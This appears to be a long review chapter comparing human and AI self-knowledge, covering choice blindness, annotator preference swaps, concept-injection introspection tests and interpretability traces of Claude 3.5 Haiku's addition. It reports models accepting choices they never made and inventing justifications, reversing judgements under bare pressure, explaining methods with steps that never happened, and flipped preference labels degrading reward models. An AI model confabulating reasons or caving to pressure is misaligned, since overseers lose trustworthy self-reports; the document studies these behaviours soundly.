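*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) investigated the suggestion with a computerised version of the task. In one experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and in the other, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as in the original study. Eight times, the computer spent five seconds showing each participant the picture they had rejected, and then they had to explain why they had chosen it. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs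 from a sheet showing all 30 pairs.

| | Colour photographs (328 swaps) | Faces (184 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps picked out afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Unreported swaps picked out afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Unswapped pairs wrongly picked out | 3% | 9% |

In the experiment with colour photographs, people almost certainly noticed most of the swaps they let pass. Before anyone told them about the trick, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the wrong pictures when asked whether they had noticed anything special. Ten had never spoken up during the task, and nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen anyway. If they knew they had not chosen it, they were not confabulating. Like Bortolotti's Swati, they gave a good reason because they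 thought that was the task.

The evidence is weaker for faces. Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not report, but this figure pools the two experiments. With faces, people later picked out only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported. However, they also picked out only 53% of the swaps they had reported, so they must have forgotten many that they had noticed. If they forgot unreported swaps at the same rate, and some of their answers were lucky guesses, they had noticed roughly half of the swaps they did not report.

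The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen when something surprises us. Pupils were wider after swaps than after real choices, even when people did not report the swap at the time. With faces, pupils also widened after swaps that people neither reported nor picked out later. With colour photographs, the increase after such swaps was not statistically significant, but there were only 16 usable trials from 11 people. Pupils widened about equally for reported and unreported swaps, whereas an earlier study by Pärnamets and colleagues found a stronger response to reported ones. The small samples make this result hard to interpret. A wider pupil shows only that the person's nervous system reacted to the mismatch. Participants' remarks, and their success in picking out the swaps, are better evidence that they were aware of it.

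It is unclear how far this applies to the card trick. Johansson and colleagues report that their opening interview questions, about whether anything had seemed odd, would by themselves have revealed only one more detection. That is far fewer than 30 people out of 41, so silent noticing was probably much rarer with the cards. But Grassi and colleagues point out that a participant may have doubted her own memory or been reluctant to accuse the person opposite her. The 13% is a good measure of how often people object, but it probably understates how often they notice.

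### Changing one's mind

Some philosophers defend the participants differently, arguing that a person who accepts a swap may have changed her choice. On this view, she pointed to one face, came to believe that she had chosen the other, and so came to prefer it. When she praises its dark hair, she is accurately reporting what she likes now, though she doesn't know that her preference has changed or what changed it. This account fits the finding that people often pick the swapped option if they have to choose again. Grassi and colleagues agree that people who are unsure of a choice may change their minds, but they think people often know they are doing so.

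This defence works better for some answers than others. "I like her dark hair" may well be true, but "I chose her because she had dark hair" is false whatever the speaker now prefers, because the woman he chose was blonde. The experimenter asked why people had made their choice, so even someone whose preference has really changed is answering that question wrongly.

People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people very confidently rejected an outcome they wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action. This suggests that people work out what they chose partly from what they remember doing, not just by comparing the face in front of them with the one they wanted.

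### Swapping an annotator's preference

Developers use people's choices between AI answers to train models. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the swap on 50 people doing this kind of work online. Each compared 20 pairs of answers. After ten of the choices, a page showed them the answer they had chosen and asked them to justify it in writing, but four of these pages instead showed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

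One participant compared two answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star and preferred the one that explained the connection to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Other justifications fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen. Wu takes these as evidence of implicit memory, meaning that participants' words reflected their real choice even though they could not identify the swap. A simpler possibility is that some people, having just read both answers, did not reread the one on the page and wrote down why they had made their original choice. Their explanations would then be accurate, and they would have missed the swap only through careless reading.

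The 9% figure includes only written objections, so it too may understate how many people noticed. In a questionnaire at the end, nine people who had never objected described the swap, and 40% of all participants showed some awareness of it. Many may also have had little to remember about their choices. Participants' choices matched the existing labels for the same pairs only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests that many pairs were close calls or that people were not reading carefully.

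In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the human preferences used to train reward models, which are programs that learn to score answers. Reversing between a sixth and a third of the preferences halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers but barely changed the usual measure of accuracy. Nobody reverses preferences like this in ordinary annotation, so the experiment shows how much damage could go unnoticed but doesn't measure how much there is.

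### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu also tested fifteen AI models, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model judged 200 pairs of answers and gave its reasons. If it had chosen B, the next message began "Great, so you preferred Response A" and included a question about what made A stronger. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

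When a model accepted a choice it hadn't made, it could defend that choice as fluently as a person could. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 chose response B, saying that B tried to refocus the conversation on practical steps, and dismissed A as "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused, clear and relevant, and criticized B for introducing a confusing tangent.

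The models had an advantage over the annotators because they could check the conversation, which still contained both answers and the model's own choice and reasons. To see how much the written reasons mattered, Wu repeated the test with models that had given only the letter of their choice. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The paper's abstract presents this jump as a general result, but only four of the fifteen models became significantly worse. One improved, and six still objected nearly every time. Even DeepSeek-R1's result is odd, since the conversation still showed the letter it had chosen.

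Being able to look up a choice did not make models stick to it. In another version of the test, Wu named the model's choice correctly, but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model switched 91.4% of the time, across thirteen models (a coding error spoiled the test for two others). The message contained no argument, and a careful judge would not reverse nine decisions out of ten because somebody disagreed, though reconsidering is reasonable when two answers are nearly equal. The models' behaviour is more like that of the people who saw the wrong picture and went along with it than like choice blindness, since nobody had misled the models about what they chose.

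Few of these models were among the most capable even when the paper came out in March 2026, so the percentages may not hold for the best models now.

### Altering a model's own words

Wu misdescribed the model's choice but left the record of it intact, whereas the card trick replaces the evidence. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) comes closer to the card trick by altering a model's answer while the model is writing it. Cetoli asked 19 models simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from there. Anyone can download these models, and each is small enough to run on a single graphics card.

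After a substitution, every model gave lower probabilities, on average, to the words it went on to write than to those in its unaltered answers. Most answers also became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. But individual models explicitly remarked on the odd word in only 1% to 46% of their answers, and in fewer than 0.1% of all answers did a model say that a word had been substituted.

Instead, models gave innocent explanations. One said that it had been "trying to be playful". Another, after answering a question correctly and apparently adding "Rowboat", apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!" A third blamed a typo in the user's question. The first two are much like the reasons people give for choosing a swapped face, because the model treats the word as its own and gives an intention for writing it.

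However, Cetoli's test made the true explanation hard to give. The program kept replacing "the" throughout the answer, so models could not name the missing word. One model's attempt read "Lantern is replaced with lantern". Nobody had told the models that tampering was possible, either, and participants in Grassi and colleagues' study often blamed themselves for pressing the wrong key before they suspected anything else.

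The fall in probability also gives only limited support to Cetoli's conclusion that every model registers the interference internally, because a stray "canoe" makes any passage harder to continue, no matter who wrote it. Testing whether models react to tampering with their own words in particular would require putting the same odd words into text they had not written and comparing the two reactions.

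### Memory and transcripts

People and models will both accept a choice they did not make and produce convincing reasons for it. Both may do so more readily when they had little reason to prefer one option. Grassi and colleagues' participants reported more swaps when they had been confident in their choice. Wu found that models were more likely to accept a false statement about a weak preference. However, Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human annotators' choice, and a model could disagree with them and still have a clear preference.

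The rates are not comparable, because Wu's annotators had to notice from memory that they were looking at the wrong answer, whereas the models could reread everything. A fairer test would let the annotators look back at both answers and at their own choice, or would edit the conversation to show the model choosing the other answer and arguing for it. A model might find the edited conversation very hard to detect, since a chat model normally writes each reply from the text of the conversation and has no separate memory of what it did earlier. It could only judge the two answers again and see whether it agreed with its supposed choice. People have a memory that is less accurate than a transcript but that an experimenter can't edit, so someone holding a picture of a solemn woman can still mention the smile of the woman they actually chose.

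For the same reason, the nine models that objected to Wu's false statements did not need privileged access to their own workings. Anybody reading the conversation could have made the same objection. A model can also check that it picked B without knowing why it did. It can repeat the reasons it gave at the time, but if those reasons left out a hint that influenced its choice, the repeated explanation will leave it out too.

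## Do people and AI models know their own decisions better than an observer does?

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access with the example of hunger. A hungry person knows she is hungry without watching herself eat, while anyone else has to infer it from her behaviour or take her word for it. To test for privileged access to the causes of a decision, researchers need a decision whose causes they can measure, the decider's own report of those causes, and a report from an observer with the same outside evidence.

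### Recovering weights from choices

Suppose a woman is choosing a home to rent and cares about its size, how quiet it is and its kitchen. A simple model of her decision scores each home from 0 to 1 on each attribute, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

value = (weight of size × size) + (weight of quiet × quiet) + (weight of kitchen × kitchen)

She takes the home with the higher value. If her weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, she prefers home A:

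| | Size | Quiet | Kitchen | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.64 |
| Home B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.60 |

A researcher who sees this choice but not the weights learns only that A's lead of 0.4 in size counted for more than B's leads of 0.6 in quiet and 0.2 in kitchen combined. Many weights would fit that, but few would fit a hundred choices between different pairs of homes. Because people are inconsistent, the weights don't have to explain every choice. In logistic regression, a common method, the researcher assumes that the chance of choosing A rises smoothly with A's lead in value, and a computer finds the weights that make the actual choices most probable.

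The researcher then asks the woman how much each attribute counted and correlates her answers with the fitted weights. The correlation measures how well her high and low answers line up with the high and low weights, not whether her numbers are right. If she says 50 for size, 20 for quiet and 30 for the kitchen, the correlation is 0.74, even though she put quiet and the kitchen in the wrong order. If she says 100, 70 and 50, the correlation is 1, even though she rated size twice as important as the kitchen when it was six times as important.

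### How accurately people report their weights

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) used this approach in five studies with 1,144 people. In three of them, each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two films. A table described both options on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for homes, or plot and dialogue for films. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, which encouraged them to read the table. Afterwards they reported how much they had cared about each attribute.

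They also reported how they combined the attributes. Only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum. The others took shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute, counting several attributes equally, or considering only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much. These shortcuts and their combinations gave six possible methods, so a random guess would be right about 17% of the time.

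| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Named the full method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, and they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. The second row shows that the result doesn't depend on them. Reported weights differed from fitted ones by only 0.13, 0.12 and 0.21 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, so people mostly got the sizes of the weights about right as well as their pattern.

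Morris and colleagues described the housing task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a much lower correlation, 0.44 on average. Three predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The experts underestimated how well people know what they care about, but their average prediction for naming the method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

### Observers who saw every choice

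Nisbett and Wilson inferred that people explain themselves with shared theories because participants' reports matched the guesses of outsiders. Morris and colleagues gave outside observers a better chance of being accurate by showing each one all the choices of an earlier participant before asking them to report that person's weights and method. They also paid observers according to their accuracy, a bonus they had not offered the original participants.

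The observers still did worse. Their average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which is 0.17 and 0.25 lower than for the people who had made the choices. Those people were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the right method. If they had relied on common knowledge about homes, or had inferred their method by looking back over their choices, the observers could have done the same and should have matched them. The comparison also concerns individuals, whereas Nisbett and Wilson averaged over participants.

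The computer fitted the weights from the same 100 choices that the observers saw, so an observer with the right software could have recovered them exactly. Deciders knew something that is hard for people to work out by looking at the choices, but that outsiders could still discover.

Their advantage may not have come from introspection either. A participant might remember that she has always hated small flats and infer that size must have mattered. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled their decider in traits such as age and background did no better than others. But they accept that they have not ruled it out. To test this, they suggest using something like a subtle visual cue to change how people choose in a way nobody would predict, then checking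 whether participants can report the change.

That experiment would be much closer to Nisbett and Wilson's. The two existing sets of results are compatible. Morris and colleagues asked participants about attributes they had just read in a table, whereas the position of the stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's study was not a listed attribute. Someone could accurately report that she cares more about quality than price without knowing that she also favours whatever is on the right.

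Other features of the studies may also have helped. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them they would have to report it. The choices were artificial and had low stakes, which may encourage simple strategies that are easy to describe. People may find it harder to report, or to admit, what sways their judgements of other people.

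Accuracy also varied widely between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Nothing the researchers measured explained much of the variation, including tests of attention and reasoning and questionnaires about how much insight people think they have. So a person's belief that she understands her own choices is little evidence that she does. Some of the variation is probably noise, since each person's correlation is calculated from nine pairs of numbers.

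People did worse in research on school choice. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024) compared the weights fitted to parents' choices with how important the parents said each attribute was, and found average correlations of only 0.38 to 0.40. The method was harsher because it compared different parents on the same attribute, so parents got no credit for knowing what matters to nearly everyone. One of the paper's studies also had only 14 choices per parent, which makes the fitted weights noisy and lowers the correlation. In that study, replacing the fitted weights with the ones parents stated would have changed only about 18% of the choices. Perhaps people know roughly what they care about, and the usual figures depend heavily on how researchers measure that knowledge.

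### Giving a model preferences to report

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, carried the method over to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. A model's ordinary preferences would make a poor test, since it could guess that people like quiet homes without knowing anything about itself. The researchers therefore gave the models random preferences:

1. They invented 100 shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a flat and Thor looking for a refrigerator. For each shopper they drew five attribute weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.
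2. They fine-tuned the models, meaning that they trained them further, on 50 choices by each shopper. The weights never appeared in the training text.
3. They had the models make new choices for each shopper and fitted weights to those choices. The fitted weights correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones, so the models had learned the preferences fairly well.
4. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models could not see any of their earlier choices.

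The researchers then trained the models on accurate reports, showing them the correct weights for half of the shoppers, and tested them on the other half.

| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

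The original models correspond to Morris and colleagues' observers. They had the same general knowledge as the fine-tuned models, but their reports were almost unrelated to the weights the fine-tuned models were using.

The training also helped with preferences that nobody had instilled. When the models chose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, but common sense could again explain it, since a model's choices and reports could draw on the same general ideas about what such a man would want for breakfast. Testing this would require seeing how well a different model could guess the weights.

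Plunkett and colleagues remark that the trained models' accuracy is similar to the best human result, which they give as about 0.80, but the two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation over nine attributes for each person and then averaged the correlations, while the models' figure pools 500 weights belonging to 100 shoppers. People could remember the 100 choices they had just made, whereas the models had no record of theirs but had trained on thousands of examples. Half the people choosing homes had to name only one attribute, while the models had to report five random numbers. It isn't obvious whether these differences favour the people or the models overall.

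Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that the models introspected. Fine-tuning may have taught a model both to choose low ceilings for Macbeth and to describe Macbeth as liking them. The model could then repeat the description without drawing on anything involved in the choice. The weights are also stable preferences, so an accurate report of them is little evidence of what happened in any single decision.

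### Did the report come from the decision?

A report can be accurate and still be a confabulation, as when Hirstein's patient happens to say "Tuesday" on a Tuesday. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) therefore treat accuracy and grounding separately in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. A report is grounded if it arises from the process it describes.

They repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of models whose internals anyone can study. The largest version they used learned to choose well long before it could report its preferences. Early in training, its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller versions learned to choose about as well, but their reports never caught up. In two of them,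 the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, for unknown reasons.

A model processes text through a series of layers. Atkinson and colleagues removed parts of what the large model had learned and found that its preferences had moved five or six layers earlier by the time its reports became accurate. They suspect that the preferences must appear early enough for the model to use its existing ability to put things into words. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model that could not report its preferences. Its reports became much more accurate.

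They then measured whether the same components drove the choice and the report. They built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. On a score where 1 means choosing and reporting relied on the same components in the same proportions, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. So at least some accurate reports seem to draw on the same stored preferences as the choices do. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the test can't establish whether a particular model's reports draw on those preferences. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate model with a low score could be a "correct confabulator".

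These findings all concern five numbers that the researchers had put into the model themselves. Knowing those numbers is very different from knowing why a model recommended one medical treatment over another.

### Can a model predict itself?

Before Plunkett and colleagues' work on weights, Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions. It did so better than a second model trained to predict the first model's answers. This suggests that the first model was using information that an observer of its behaviour doesn't have.

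Plunkett and colleagues explain why a model's ability to predict its own answers falls short of what we want from an explanation, a limit that Binder and colleagues had already acknowledged. A model could predict its answer by working it out internally and then reporting the part the question asks about. Similarly, a woman can predict that she would choose tea over coffee by imagining being offered both, without learning why she would choose it.

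Other comparisons have not shown that models know their own decisions better than an observer does. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities that the models gave to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than other models' answers did. In another experiment, a model correctly identified its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. But it did so after writing a sentence, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* notes that the sentence contained cues that an observer could also have used.

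### Planting a concept inside a model

To rule out cues of this sort, researchers can change something inside the model that does not appear in the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes tests of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and researchers can find the pattern that goes with a particular concept. Lindsey added such a pattern to a model's internal state and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In one case he injected the pattern for text in capital letters, and the model reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best performers, detected injections about 20% of the time and rarely reported one when there was none.

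Lindsey counts a model's correct report about its own state as introspection only if the model registers that state before or while it reports it. If an injected pattern just makes a model more likely to say "love", the model can say "love" without noticing anything about itself. Lindsey accepts that some reports that look introspective are confabulations.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that an open model can detect that something odd has happened without being able to identify what. When it can't identify the concept, it tends to name a common, concrete one. This is rather like the human cases, in that the model has some real information that its state is unusual and fills in the rest with a plausible guess.

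Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking any questions. They fixed the wording of that first part in advance, so the injection could not leave clues in the text. When they asked whether a concept had been injected, the injection raised the model's probability of answering "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added a document explaining how a model might detect injections, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

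When they looked inside the model, they found a much stronger "yes" in its later layers, though it weakened again in the last two or three. The model could also pick the injected concept from a list of nine far more often than chance, but its accuracy ranged from 99.9% for "programming" to zero for "cats" and "bread".

Some of the results are reasons for caution. Injections hardly changed the model's answers to plain factual questions, but they moved its answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. The model did about as well when the researchers told it, falsely, that they had retrained it, which suggests that it had little information about what they had actually done. A larger Llama model's accuracy fell from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing, when researchers gave it the document that had helped Qwen. Because the same document can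 have such different effects, a single detection rate is weak evidence of what a model can report.

### Noticing what is wrong, or only that something is

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that none of this establishes introspection. To count as introspection, they say, a report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. It must also come from a representation of those states, and not merely be an effect of them.

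Singh and colleagues found that one group of experiments fails the first condition. Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences with labels derived from its own internal activity, then asked it to predict the label of a new sentence. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to simple classifiers that had access only to the input words, and the classifiers did at least as well as the models. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common answer.

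Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition, because the injected concept does not appear in the text. But it compares only injections with ordinary trials, so a model could pass by noticing that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept but nothing is injected. Lindsey's basic result had held in both Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B. When the models could choose only between an injection and nothing, they often called the gaslight trials injections. When they could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, they still failed to tell the two manipulations apart.

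This is a good control, and it shows that the report "I detect an injected thought" goes beyond what those models could know. But people might fail a similar test. The patient who said she had moved her arm because she felt like stretching could not distinguish the effect of a doctor's electrode from her own wishes. Singh and colleagues say that a system could monitor its states well and still not know where they came from. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack it.

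Their second condition may also be stricter than an explanation requires. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large. The rule could be reliable without representing its own state in any interesting sense. That matters for deciding whether models are self-aware, but someone who wants to know why a model turned down her loan application only needs an accurate report that would have been different if the cause had been different.

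Other research has narrowed the disagreement but not settled it. In the current version of their paper, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that models can report interventions, and they leave open whether their Qwen model could pass the gaslight test. Singh and colleagues also ask for evidence about the mechanism behind the reports, and they cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) as a first step. That paper found that models could detect injections with no false positives across a range of prompts. It traced the ability to some components that gather evidence of an anomaly and others that gate the answer, and found that the ability appears only in the training that follows text prediction. More recently, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) varied where in a text the injection occurred and found that models' reports tracked the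 position, which a vague sense that something is odd would not explain.

These experiments test whether a model can notice a planted concept, which falls short of knowing the reasons for its decisions. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) comes closer by injecting a pattern associated with pain. The pattern changed how models behaved, and researchers could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. Yet the models reported it no more often than in matched control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

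### Can people and models learn to do better?

The models in the pain experiment could learn to name the state without error, so the information was available to them. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, similarly proposes that people miss many of their own mental processes but would become aware of them if they paid attention. Morris compares this to a well-known experiment in which people concentrating on another task fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene, though they could easily see the gorilla if they attended to it.

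Morris does not expect attention to reveal everything. Someone estimating how common murder is might notice that she is trying to think of examples and that they come to mind easily, but not how her memory finds them. He describes the evidence as circumstantial. Much of it comes from therapy and meditation, where practitioners already assume that people can learn to notice their automatic thoughts. A patient who says she now sees why she gets angry may have learned either to observe herself or to repeat her therapist's theory of anger.

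Training a model on correct reports carries the same risk. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training of this type produces "causal bypass", in which a model learns to give the right report without relying on the internal state being reported. Intervening on the model during training fixed this. Small models also appear to succeed in a cruder way, by saying yes whenever someone asks about an injection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) therefore asks them which of several sentences the researchers altered, so always saying yes does not help.

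Researchers can't directly change a patient's reasons in this way, but they could still test Morris's idea by measuring weights. Everyone in the study of homes and films was told to pay attention to how they were choosing, so the study can't show whether the instruction helped. An experiment could test this by giving the instruction to only half the participants. If attention made people's reports more accurate but didn't improve observers' guesses, better general theories about how people choose would not explain the improvement.

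## Is the method they describe the method they used?

In the studies of homes and films, people reported fairly accurately how much weight they had given each attribute, but fewer than half could name the method they had used to combine them. In other tasks, people describe their methods easily. Someone who has just multiplied 17 by 45 in her head can usually say that she got 315 along the way. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) proposed a theory of when such reports are accurate, partly in response to Nisbett and Wilson. Its distinctions are also useful for AI models, which may write out steps while solving a problem or describe a method after answering.

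### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

In this theory, short-term memory holds the few things, perhaps four, that a person is attending to at any moment. She can put these into words directly. When her attention moves on, she keeps some of them in long-term memory, where she may or may not find them later, and loses the rest. If she never attended to something, she can only guess at it.

Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head holds several numbers in short-term memory. They might multiply 7 by 45, carrying a 3, to get 315, then add 450 to get 765. If they think aloud, they can say each number as it comes up. Adding 3 and 4 has no such steps, because adults remember the answer instead of working it out. They can say that they just knew it was 7, but not how their memory found it. With practice, Ericsson and Simon say, a process typically runs about ten times faster and its intermediate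 results no longer pass through short-term memory. If so, an expert may be less able than a beginner to describe what she does.

The accuracy of a report also depends on what the researcher asks for and when. Someone who is thinking aloud only has to say what is already on her mind. If she has to explain each step, she must look for reasons she would not otherwise have attended to, which can change how she does the task. If she is asked only after she has finished, she may remember a short task well, but after dozens of similar problems she will have forgotten most of the details and may confuse one problem with another.

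Ericsson and Simon particularly distrust general questions at the end of a session, such as "How did you do these tasks?" A participant might remember her procedure, generalise from a few problems she recalls, or redo one and see what she does. But she might also use "general knowledge on how one ought to do these tasks", in which case her answer may have little to do with what she did. The researcher can't tell from the answer which of these she relied on. They cite a better approach from interviews with pilots returning from combat, who had to think of a particular occasion when they had felt disoriented and describe what they saw, heard or felt.

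Leading questions cause a similar problem. If a researcher asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a participant can say yes without remembering anything. Her answer is much better evidence if she mentions X unprompted while describing how she solved the problem. Likewise, a researcher who asks people how they added two numbers, and offers them a choice between "remembered it" and "counted up", will get answers even from people who don't know how they did it.

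Ericsson and Simon argue that Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave inaccurate reports because the researchers asked about things the participants had never attended to. This may well be true of the shoppers and the position of the stockings, and it is certainly true of the readers who had to say how a story would have affected them without one of its passages. However, this explains the participants' mistakes without making their answers more reliable, and they still gave reasons when they could have said they didn't know.

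The theory also suggests that the studies of homes and films may have underestimated what people know about their methods. Participants described their method only after making 100 choices. More participants might have described it correctly if they had thought aloud while making a few of those choices.

### Does thinking aloud change the thinking?

According to Ericsson and Simon's theory, thinking aloud may slow people down, especially if they have to turn images into words, but it should not change the steps they take. Results with verbal trick questions fit this prediction, because people who thought aloud did no worse than a control group. Their spoken thoughts, unlike their answers, also showed that most of those who answered correctly had stopped to reflect, but a few had not.

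In some experiments on recognising faces and on insight problems (Maier's two cords is one), however, talking made people do worse. Asking for explanations is riskier still, because someone who has to justify her choice may look for the option she can best justify instead of the best one. Her explanation could then accurately describe a decision that the request for an explanation had changed.

Even if talking doesn't affect how well people do, they may leave out thoughts they had or report ones they didn't have. Invented thoughts usually do more harm, because researchers will analyse them as if they were real. Ericsson and Simon treat what people say as data that a theory of their thinking has to account for, like response times or eye movements, rather than taking it at face value.

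### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's description of its method with a trace of its internal computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It said 95. When they asked how it got that, it said that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. Many people learn this method at school, but the trace shows something else:

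1. One path estimates the size of the sum. Components that respond to numbers of roughly the right size activate another component, which stands for a sum near 92.
2. Another path finds the last digit. Components that respond to numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate an entry in what is effectively a memorised addition table, and this entry favours sums ending in 5.
3. Together, the two results favour 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

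The estimate can be rough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate from 91 to 99 would lead to 95. The two paths also run in parallel, whereas with the school method you can't finish adding the tens until you know whether there is a 1 to carry.

The researchers checked the trace by suppressing parts of the model. When they suppressed the component for the number ending in 6, the last-digit path shut down and the size path stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, as one would expect if it had kept the 9 in the tens place and added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the rough size components disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last digit. These results are good evidence that the two paths are separate.

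The same experiments show that the three steps above are too simple. The closest number to 92 that ends in 8 is 88, not 98, so something else must have kept the first digit at 9. A more detailed trace includes a third path that estimates the sum more precisely. Also, suppressing the component for the number ending in 9 produced 91, although 6 plus 6 ends in 2. The researchers warn against reading too much into these particular wrong answers.

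Lindsey and colleagues ran a clearer test on a different task. They found that the model uses the same table entry when it predicts dates in academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model could get the year of publication, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the last digit changed as expected and the prediction became 1998.

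### How wrong was the explanation?

Haiku's explanation was partly right. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5. But the explanation left out the estimate of the sum's size and included a carried 1 that does not appear in the trace.

Barez and colleagues classify this as a failure of completeness and call such explanations "lossy, not false". That describes the missing estimate well, but it understates the problem with the carried 1. If the model did not carry anything, its explanation included a step that never happened, which is the more harmful kind of error in a person's report. The trace is incomplete, so the model may have carried in a way the researchers did not see, but they have no evidence of it.

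Ericsson and Simon's account of adding 3 and 4 fits this case well. Haiku had written only "95", so the conversation contained no steps for it to look back at. When the researchers then asked for its method, it gave the one that people usually describe. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learns to add through a separate process that nobody designed step by step, so its explanation need not match how it adds.

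A person could give the same explanation as Haiku and be right. If she adds 36 and 59 by the school method, she holds the carried 1 in short-term memory and can report it.

### What the trace leaves out

Anthropic justified looking inside the model partly by comparing it with people, who don't know all the details of how their own brains work. But the trace this produces is also a kind of explanation, and it could be unfaithful.

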